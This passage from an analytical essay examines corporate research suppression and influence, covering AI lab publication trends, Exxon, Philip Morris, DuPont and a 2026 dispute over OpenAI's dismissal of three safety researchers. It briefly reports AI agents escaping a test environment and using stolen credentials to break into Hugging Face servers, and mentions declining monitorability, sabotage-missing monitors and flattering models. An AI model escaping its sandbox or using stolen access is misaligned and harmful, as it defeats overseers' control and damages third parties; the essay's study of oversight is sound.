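Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found signs of a general decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They thought that DeepMind might be holding papers back for competitive reasons, but also that it had shifted from research to product development. A scientist who moves from research to improving Gemini may write fewer papers even if the company blocks none.

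In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to identify papers with at least one author from industry. The share of these papers was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but had fallen notably from its peak between 2018 and 2021.

A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share would have had to drop by about 45 percent before the number of industry papers fell. The study also left out the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, and whatever companies posted only on their own websites. The study is better evidence of a growing share of papers from universities and other institutions than of companies hiding their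 results.

Company papers meanwhile began to report experiments more thoroughly. Until 2017, university papers generally gave more of the information needed to repeat an experiment, such as code, data and hardware details, but from 2018 industry papers led on more of the measures than university papers did. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly the papers whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, published papers would make companies look more open even while they withheld their most valuable work.

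The topics of the papers give another clue. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise when people use AI, and adjusted the counts for how many of each paper's authors worked at the institutions. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
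| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behavior | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial reasons to avoid studying or publicizing problems that could harm sales or attract regulators. But companies published relatively often on their models' false statements, which are also embarrassing. Perhaps they study the faults they must fix to sell a product and leave others to universities, some of which have medical schools. Only 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers covered risky uses, so corporate secrecy can't be the only reason these uses are neglected.

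### Unfavorable results that labs do publish

Labs do publish some unfavorable findings about their own models. Even during the disputes of 2020, Google released a paper showing that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After company reviews, the authors had removed a discussion of how this might break the law, but the published paper still included the finding, and other scientists could build on it.

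More recently, Anthropic has described how people used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts, and it has published research on models that flatter their users. OpenAI published a paper in 2026 on the decline of monitorability, and Pachocki publicly admitted that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction". Korbak and colleagues quote this admission in their letter about their dismissal.

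These publications show that labs release some unfavorable findings, but most concern faults that competing models share. A customer who reads that language models flatter people has little reason to switch companies. The comparisons that DeepMind reportedly blocked would have given customers such a reason. Labs may therefore find it easier to publish problems with the technology in general than problems specific to their own products. Anthropic's judgment that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 is an exception, though it appeared in an exercise that both companies had agreed to.

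A lab can also benefit from publishing a fault in its model. Doing so shows regulators that the lab looks for problems, helps it recruit safety researchers, and may make the model sound powerful. The decision to publish is therefore weak evidence that the lab would publish a finding without such benefits, though the finding is no less true or useful to other scientists because of them.

### Why published papers do not reveal what is missing

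The number of unfavorable papers that readers see is

published = unfavorable findings × share that the company lets through

A lab that publishes 10 unfavorable papers in a year may have had 12 such findings or 100, and the public literature would look the same either way. A second lab that publishes 3 may have released every unfavorable finding it had, so counting these papers can make the more honest lab look worse.

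Withholding results can mislead readers even when every published figure is correct. If a lab runs ten tests of how often its model conceals errors and gets rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent, the average is 5.5 percent. If it publishes only the five lowest results, the published average is 3 percent. Another lab could still confirm each published result by repeating the test.

The outside checking that Merton relied on would not correct this mistake, because it covers only published findings. Outsiders might eventually discover the higher rates themselves, but only in models they can test, and they would not know which conditions to try.

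Some findings are never published because nobody did the research. Google asked its researchers to consult lawyers and public relations staff before starting on a sensitive topic. A scientist who expects months of emails with them may pick an easier subject, and then there is no refused paper to count. Readers also can't tell from a published paper whether the authors chose any cautious wording themselves.

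### A record that would let readers judge

A useful record would begin at the start of a study. The lab would register the question, the date and the people responsible, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. When the researchers submitted a draft for review, the lab would keep it and note each change it requested, which department requested it and why. The final entry would give the decision and its date, or explain why the researchers had abandoned the study.

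Much of this would have to stay confidential for a time. An independent body could hold the full register and publish yearly totals, which would reveal no trade secrets. They might show, for example, that a lab had approved 36 of 40 papers favorable to its products (90 percent) and 8 of 20 unfavorable ones (40 percent). The lab might have approved fewer unfavorable papers because they were worse or revealed more about its methods. To check, outside referees could read both groups without knowing the lab's decisions. They could also compare first drafts with published versions, which would have exposed the change of emphasis in Google's paper on recommendation systems.

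Labs could leave awkward studies out of the register, so the independent body would need to ask current and former researchers in confidence whether the register was complete. It would also need to compare the register with what the lab's scientists worked on, because if a topic disappeared after the review rules changed, that would suggest researchers had stopped proposing it.

METR's review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was a limited outside check on what a company publishes. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark which of its conclusions rested on evidence the public could not see. There was a lot of such evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could judge whether that evidence supported the report,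 but to judge whether the report left out any studies, it would have needed a list of those Anthropic had begun.

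## Whether accurate research changes the employer: Exxon and Philip Morris

A company can let its scientists publish an unwelcome finding and then ignore it. Exxon's scientists published good forecasts of global warming for years while its executives told the public that nobody could make such forecasts reliably. Philip Morris kept a careful study of nicotine out of a journal and closed the laboratory that produced it. The research was sound in both cases, so they help distinguish how good a scientist's judgment is from how much it influences the employer.

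### Exxon's climate research

In 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black showed the company's Management Committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon then began its own climate modeling. A 1982 briefing marked proprietary, with a forecast by Exxon's own staff, circulated widely among managers.

Company scientists did most of the modeling with university researchers. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) identified 12 temperature projections from models that company scientists had built or run, and 11 of them came from work with academic co-authors. Seven came from a 1985 model of how the oceans delay warming by storing heat. The company's scientists were also active in the field, writing or co-writing 72 peer-reviewed publications between 1982 and 2014.

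### How accurate the projections were

Supran and colleagues searched those publications and 32 internal documents for forecasts that gave future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003, including four that company scientists had taken from other researchers. They digitized the graphs and compared each projection with actual temperatures up to 2019.

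The simpler comparison was of degrees of warming per decade. But a model can describe the climate correctly and still miss because its users expected too much or too little carbon dioxide. A second comparison therefore adjusted for the change in "forcing", the extra energy that the atmosphere traps, in watts per square meter:

change in forcing = 5.35 × ln(later CO₂ ÷ starting CO₂)

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × projected warming ÷ change in forcing

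Suppose a projection had carbon dioxide rising from 340 to 420 parts per million and temperatures rising by 0.6°C. The change in forcing would be about 1.13 watts per square meter, which implies about 2.0°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. Supran and colleagues compared the warming per doubling implied by projections like this with the same figure for the real climate.

A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade (63 percent), and 12 passed after the adjustment (75 percent). When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade (83 percent) and 9 passed after the adjustment (75 percent). The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from about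 the same period.

These pass rates call for some caution because a projection with a wide margin of error passes more easily, and the two graphs that failed on warming per decade had no error margins. The 16 projections are also far from independent, since seven share one model.

Wide margins do not raise a projection's skill score, the study's other measure. The score is 100 percent for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, it would score about 75 percent. The company's 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and the 18 outside projections averaged 69 percent. The earliest projection, from 1977, scored low because it predicted too much warming.

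Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped fund it. But other researchers can repeat the calculations from the company's graphs.

### What the company told the public

According to an internal memo from 1988, Exxon's public position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The table compares some later statements, collected by Supran and colleagues, with what company scientists had found.

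| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Their projections showed warming, with an uncertainty of about 21 percent | In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed projections as based on "completely unproven climate models" or speculation |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years, according to estimates from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004 the company said uncertainty still limited its ability to determine the human role |
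| 600 rather than 450 parts per million of CO₂ | 1.3°C more warming, according to the 1982 projection | In 2015 the next chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to tell |

Raymond could not have known in 1999 how well the projections would match 2019 temperatures, so the skill scores alone do not show that he misled anyone. The error margins are better evidence because managers had them at the time. Company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen, and the uncertainty in their projections was not much larger than the 16 percent in academic ones.

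ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. It says that its understanding of climate science developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics have misrepresented internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. The first claim is largely consistent with Supran and colleagues' finding that the company knew about as much as academics did, but it does not explain why executives sounded so much less certain than their own scientists.

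The study compared Exxon's research with its public statements, not with its investments. Exxon may have used the forecasts in planning that outsiders haven't examined. The projections also don't show whether the scientists who made them ever objected to what the executives were saying.

### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

In 1980 Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to help find a substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart and blood vessels. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* is his sworn account, given in the US government's lawsuit against the tobacco companies.

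To test nicotine substitutes, DeNoble first needed a good test for nicotine itself. He and his colleague Paul Mele put rats in a chamber with two levers, one that sent nicotine into the rat's vein and one that did nothing. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and kept pressing it, and they pressed more often when each press delivered less nicotine. Earlier experimenters had used food to get rats started, which made it hard to tell what the animals were working for, but DeNoble and Mele got their rats to press the lever without food.

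They then gave the rats one of two drugs. Mecamylamine blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and rats that received it stopped taking nicotine. Hexamethonium blocks nicotine's effects only in the rest of the body, and rats that received it kept taking nicotine. The rats were therefore pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain. Rats will work harder for cocaine than for nicotine, and DeNoble cautioned managers that self-administration alone does not prove a drug addictive.

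The company treated the laboratory's findings very differently:

| Finding | What Philip Morris did |
|---|---|
| Rats press a lever to get nicotine | Approved a paper, then made DeNoble withdraw it |
| Rats develop tolerance to nicotine | Refused permission to publish |
| Nicotine is more rewarding together with acetaldehyde, another substance in smoke | Kept the work secret and gave acetaldehyde a code name |
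| Rats behave normally when nicotine stops | Encouraged publication |

Philip Morris may have kept the acetaldehyde result secret out of ordinary commercial caution, because it might have been useful in a product. That does not explain the company's other decisions. The only study DeNoble's managers encouraged him to publish made nicotine look less addictive.

Managers approved the lever paper in January 1983, after a review that DeNoble believed had included the legal department, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review. In July, two months before its planned publication, his supervisors told him to withdraw it. The company promoted him in August.

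That November the company's president toured the laboratory and asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told him to expand the laboratory, but on April 5 they closed it. He had to stop the experiments and kill the animals. He was told that the laboratory was closed because its work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

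DeNoble found another job within about two weeks, but he still wasn't free to publish because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 Philip Morris refused him permission to publish, and in 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. One appeared, but they withdrew the other, the lever paper, for a second time after a company lawyer sent a threatening letter. Both men testified to a congressional subcommittee in April 1994, and the journal published the lever paper in 2006.

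Some details, such as what executives said in private, depend on DeNoble's memory many years later. The central facts have better support. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reported in 1994 that the journal's former editor had confirmed the 1983 withdrawal. Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published. That was true, but the company would not comment on this paper.

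Jack Henningfield, a government expert on addiction, said the paper's withdrawal had set the field back at least six years. He was an old colleague of DeNoble's and had received a draft. Withholding the paper delayed outside scientists and deprived them of evidence from a cigarette company, but it did not stop them from concluding that nicotine was addictive, as the US surgeon general declared in 1988.

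### Accuracy and influence

The scientists at both companies formed their views by the standards of their disciplines. Exxon's scientists worked with academics, whose influence may have helped keep the models sound. DeNoble had much less contact with academics. For about two years he could not discuss his animal research even with other Philip Morris scientists, and staff brought in the rats at night or very early in the morning. Outside referees still accepted his work. He had learned his methods at universities before joining the company, and they evidently remained sound through four years of secrecy.

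The scientists at the two companies differed mainly in whether they could state their views. Exxon's scientists published on the subject that most threatened their employer, while DeNoble, at Philip Morris, could publish only what his managers chose. Scientists outside the company could do little to help him. The editor of the journal that had accepted one of his papers knew in 1983 that Philip Morris had stopped its publication, but he considered the matter confidential and didn't discuss it publicly until federal investigators approached him in 1994.

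Neither group of scientists changed what their employer told the public, but a company can use a scientist's work and reputation without accepting the scientist's judgment. After DeNoble presented the acetaldehyde results, Philip Morris executives wanted to know which mixture rats found most rewarding, and they discussed a product for South America. DeNoble did not know whether anything came of this. To prepare the company's response to public-health reports that called smoking addictive, his managers also asked him to review them as if he were an academic with no inside information.

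The lever paper's accuracy may even have made the company more likely to suppress it. During the president's visit, the lawyer asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to test for addiction, and DeNoble said it would. An eccentric experiment would have been easy to dismiss in court, but this one met the standards that outsiders would apply. At an earlier presentation, an executive had objected to the commercial risk rather than the finding, asking why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

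The packaging chemist could face the same difficulty. Outside colleagues can help her make her measurements more convincing, but if her managers' real worry is that customers will believe the results, better measurements give the managers more reason to keep the results private.

### What two notorious cases can prove

These two cases show that good research, even when published, does not always change a company's position. They cannot show how often it fails to, since people know about them largely because things went wrong. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because it had actively challenged climate science and had left the largest public collection of projections, and DeNoble's account comes from a lawsuit.

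Suppose that scientists at 100 companies report a serious problem with a product, and 90 of the companies fix it. Journalists and lawyers later expose eight of the other ten. They have no reason to investigate the 90, which changed their products quietly and were never sued. The public record would contain eight failures and no successes, even though research had changed the decision at 90 companies. The real share of companies that act on such research could just as easily be far lower than 90 percent.

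Similar documents have emerged from other fossil fuel companies, but they add less evidence than their number suggests, because those companies had much the same reason to doubt the science and investigators were looking for the same pattern. The famous cases in which research did change a company are not a representative sample either, though one of them shows what can make a company listen to its scientists.

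### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont lobbied against restrictions for years, but in 1975 it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

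*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence on CFCs and ozone in June 1986. McFarland had previously worked at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government research agency. The two scientists used models and assumptions similar to those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report, but they also knew from industry data that CFC production was growing again. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario, and concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. Senior management agreed. That September DuPont came out in favor of international limits, and the following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production.

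DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. CFCs had become only marginally profitable, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that unless governments restricted CFCs. Steed thought strict American regulation was inevitable if the industry did nothing.

But profit alone does not explain the timing. Substitutes were also expensive in the early 1980s, and DuPont stopped funding research on them at a time when official estimates of ozone loss were falling and regulators had lost interest. By 1986 scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and regulators were again threatening to act. The assessment by Steed and McFarland probably mattered because it reached managers when rejecting it had become costly.

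Outside scientists also played a part. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers with influencing DuPont, and through it other companies and governments. Their influence is easier to see in DuPont's next decision. In a letter of March 4, 1988, quoted in the critical Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*, the company's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Three weeks after the letter, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

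The Los Angeles Times reported that the company at first gave no timetable. Substitutes still offered the prospect of better profits, but that had been true on March 4 too, whereas the panel's measurements were new. The chairman had also repeated the 1975 promise in his letter, which made it awkward for DuPont to go on as before once other scientists had found the damage.

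## Whether an employer tolerates outside ties that become costly

Philip Morris kept Victor DeNoble away from outside scientists. OpenAI made Tomek Korbak its technical contact for the evaluator METR, then dismissed him in the autumn of 2026 along with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. The records that could show who is right are still private.

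### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to the Associated Press, they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang, a program manager, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

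On September 1 the news site The Information used a leak to report on the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that the technique would make the model harder to monitor. On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. The Journal's sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A week later the researchers published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied publicly the next day.

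### The grounds for dismissal

*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, from CBS News, quotes OpenAI as writing that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the researchers' dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not describe the violations or connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

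The researchers have been more specific, so most of the detail comes from them:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's defense | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | What he told METR and what his instructions allowed |
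| **Balesni** | Not stated in the letter | Managers knew about his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents | The documents he shared and whether anyone approved them |
| **Wang** | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident | Her requests to IT and the record of what she opened |

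Korbak adds that OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing. Wang writes that she told the executive about the message within minutes. Her account doesn't involve outside organizations, so the Journal's first description may not fit all three cases. OpenAI's first statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), was broader. It referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which could cover Wang's email as well as documents sent to METR.

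Nobody seems to dispute that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that Wang had once been allowed to access the executive's email. The main disagreement is over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be right, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential documents but no settled rule about what its official contact may tell an investigator.

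The researchers deny leaking the Astra story and say they do not know who did. They say the article harmed their attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor. This is a plausible reason not to leak, though people sometimes act against their own plans. They also mention a rumor about a memo written for the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI's statements to the press do not accuse them of wrongdoing over either the story or the memo.

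### The researchers' argument

Korbak and colleagues defend themselves, but their larger argument is about the people still at OpenAI. They say safety staff need frequent, candid contact with outside experts because the company can't solve safety problems alone. Until the dismissals, they write, OpenAI had encouraged such contact, and Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. If the company now dismisses people for what was normal a month earlier, and doesn't explain what is allowed, the remaining employees have to guess. They will then talk less, both to outsiders and to one another, and dangers will go unnoticed for longer.

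This argument holds even if the three are not innocent. Suppose Korbak did send METR something he should have kept back. His colleagues still don't know what it was, so they can't tell which of their own messages are safe. If one of them thinks a message to an evaluator carries a 1 percent chance that she will lose her job and $2 million in unvested equity, her expected loss is $20,000 per message, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A clear rule permitting the message would remove nearly all of that expected loss, and even a clear rule forbidding it would at least let her ask for an exception.

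The evidence that people have actually gone quiet is weak. The researchers write that their former colleagues are afraid to speak. They could know this from friends, but frightened employees are more likely to confide in them than contented ones are. Wang argued on social media that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gave a partly similar account. He said the main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, and that the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a separate memo about security. Both accounts come from people OpenAI dismissed, but having two makes it harder to treat the 2026 case as a single misunderstanding.

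The letter ends with three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and should not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR or narrowing its access.
2. OpenAI and its competitors should not adopt designs that make models still harder to monitor while they rely on monitoring for safety.
3. OpenAI should publicly support discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and state clearly how employees may work with them.

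The second recommendation restates the position of the 2025 paper on monitorability. The third is the most useful for deciding the dispute, because OpenAI could provide what is requested without admitting that it had treated anyone unfairly.

### OpenAI's case

Any company needs to decide who may disclose its secrets. If the packaging chemist's manager asks her to send film samples to a university, that does not give her permission to send the recipe. An AI lab has more at stake, because its internal documents may describe weaknesses in its security or in how it monitors its models. The Hugging Face investigation was about a break-in with stolen credentials. It also concerned another company's servers, so OpenAI may have owed Hugging Face some confidentiality, regardless of what METR needed to know.

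An employee also can't judge well alone what is safe to share. Balesni removed sensitive details from his documents, but a reader who already knows other details can learn a lot from one that looks harmless. He worked with other companies, some of them presumably OpenAI's competitors, who would want to know which designs OpenAI was considering. A lawyer or security specialist might catch something that a conscientious alignment researcher would miss.

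OpenAI could fairly apply the same reasoning to email. An executive's inbox may contain salaries, legal advice and plans for dismissals, and an employer might expect someone who has access but doesn't need it to stay out. Wang's explanation makes her conduct sound like an accident that she reported promptly, for which dismissal seems harsh. But OpenAI alleges a pattern, and she may have done things she did not describe or did not consider important.

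OpenAI's silence about details is weak evidence against it. Employers often decline to discuss dismissals because of privacy or possible lawsuits, and OpenAI could hardly publish the information it was accusing people of mishandling. But its silence makes the accusation impossible to answer, and it could have given the three a written explanation without publishing anything.

OpenAI's best evidence that it was not punishing opinions is that many employees expressed them and kept their jobs. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about slowing the pace of AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers who repeatedly opposed company strategy in public, which they could do because competitors would gladly hire them. Some had criticized a pro-AI political group, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned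 a plan to give it another $25 million.

But an employer may tolerate even embarrassing opinions and still object when employees give outsiders information, such as test results or internal documents, that lets them check the company's claims. OpenAI's tolerance of outspoken researchers therefore does not show whether it would tolerate someone who gave an evaluator unwelcome facts. It also does not show whether Korbak did so, since OpenAI cooperated with METR's report on the incident.

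### The outside assessors who arrived in November

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI continued the work, and on November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that assessors can receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run.

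Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

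The rules on talking to employees are stricter, and they are directly relevant to what happened to Korbak. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

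Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

The confirmation rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes and rumors, but it could also discourage candor. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, managers learn that someone has raised the problem. If only five approved employees know about that system, the managers can probably guess who it was. Like Curtis and Taylor's auditors, the engineer may be less willing to speak without anonymity. Apollo could avoid this by first finding the fault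 in the monitoring data, but it would need to know where to look.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee does not need approval to talk to a colleague. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it broke the promise, and added that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

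The dismissals may not have caused the restrictions. OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessment on September 22, more than a week before the dismissals became public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles gave the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. Lawyers might also have narrowed Altman's broad promise even without the dismissals. If a September draft of the agreements had no list of approved employees and the November version did, the dispute would be a likely reason for the change.

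The November rules partly meet the researchers' request for clarity. An employee now has a better idea of whether she may talk to Apollo, but fewer employees may do it freely. The rules cover only these assessments, not what a safety researcher may discuss with a former colleague at a university or another lab.

### How outside ties affected the three researchers

The researchers' outside ties probably helped them keep their own view of monitorability. By their account, they had started the 2025 paper before taking the jobs they later lost, and they still held its position after Korbak had investigated at the company why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. But OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the same paper and publicly shared their worry, so holding the view did not by itself put them at odds with management. The letter is also weaker evidence than something they wrote while employed,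 because they had already lost their jobs by October.

They write that OpenAI was "much more than a job" and that its work with METR was among their proudest achievements, so they do not fit Gouldner's picture of the cosmopolitan with little loyalty to the employer. Like Glaser's medical researchers, they seem to have been committed to both their field and their company, and they addressed their complaint to the company's oversight bodies. If their account is right, strong commitment to an employer does not protect someone who also acts on a commitment to the profession. If OpenAI's account is right, they may have broken a rule without noticing because they were so confident that the two commitments were compatible.

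By his own account, Korbak's outside ties exposed him to dismissal. Balesni's may have done the same, since his disputed work depended on sharing documents with other companies. Wang warned that people who work closely with outside safety groups could be next, but her own case gives this little support, since the reason she reports was an executive's email. Her work with outsiders could still have made OpenAI less willing to forgive her, but no public evidence shows this.

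An official contact takes a risk that other employees don't, even if she is careful. If each message has a probability *p* of containing something that an investigator later considers improper, the chance of at least one such message among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each message has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking a rule, someone who sends 200 messages has a 63 percent chance of sending at least one that does. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is only roughly true, since a person who misunderstands a rule will break it repeatedly. Still, an investigator who reads the correspondence of an employee who sends many messages will often find a violation, even if that employee was not unusually careless. The number of violations therefore means little unless the investigator also knows how serious they were and what a similar search of other employees would have found.

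The researchers' reputation outside the company helped them be heard. National news organizations covered their letter, partly because the researchers were known for work that reporters could describe, and OpenAI had to defend itself publicly. Their reputation does not seem to have brought reinstatement or a full explanation. As far as the announced terms show, the evaluators they had worked with did not make the researchers' return a condition of cooperating with OpenAI. The evaluators may have had reasons other than dependence on the company. The researchers had asked for the partnerships to continue, and a boycott by METR and Apollo would have left OpenAI's models with less outside scrutiny.

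### Records and rules that would settle the dispute

Someone whom both sides trusted, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could read the relevant records without publishing them. The researchers could waive their privacy, which would remove one of OpenAI's reasons for silence. Four kinds of evidence would favor one account over the other:

| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
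|---|---|---|
| Policies in force during the investigation | A dated policy plainly prohibited the disclosures | The policy was a draft, or allowed the official contact to decide |
| What the three shared or opened | Secrets that had nothing to do with the assigned work | Material that METR or the cross-company project needed |
| What managers knew | The three concealed what they were doing | Managers had approved it or watched it happen |
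| Treatment of other employees | OpenAI dismissed others for similar violations | Others got a warning, or nothing |

The last comparison matters most for whether outside ties made the employer less tolerant. Employees also share confidential information with customers, suppliers and investors. If OpenAI normally warned employees who sent too much to a customer but dismissed someone who sent too much equally sensitive information to METR, the kind of outsider would be a likely reason for the difference. The judge would have to examine each of the three separately, because OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another.

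A future rule would need to specify what an employee may tell an evaluator without asking first, which is the question OpenAI and the researchers disagree about. It could allow anything within the written scope of an assessment, prohibit sharing a short list of things, such as passwords and model weights, and name a person who must decide on everything else within two working days. An employee who followed the rule, or made an honest mistake and reported it, would get a warning at most. To dismiss an official contact, the company would have to give written reasons and let the evaluator interview her before she left. California's SB 53 includes none of these provisions.

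Such a rule would protect conversations but would not require OpenAI to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about model development. A lab could let its safety researchers talk freely to Apollo, read an alarming report and still continue training the model.

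## Whether researchers at rival AI labs act as one profession

Researchers at rival AI labs lack the power to refuse work collectively, which licensed professionals have to some degree. If researchers at every large lab refused to work on a model that had failed a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI would find it harder to ignore an alarming report on that test. Since 2024, researchers at competing companies have signed several public statements together, but OpenAI and Anthropic themselves supported the largest of these, which makes it hard to tell whether the signers were acting independently as professionals or agreeing with management.

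### The "right to warn" letter

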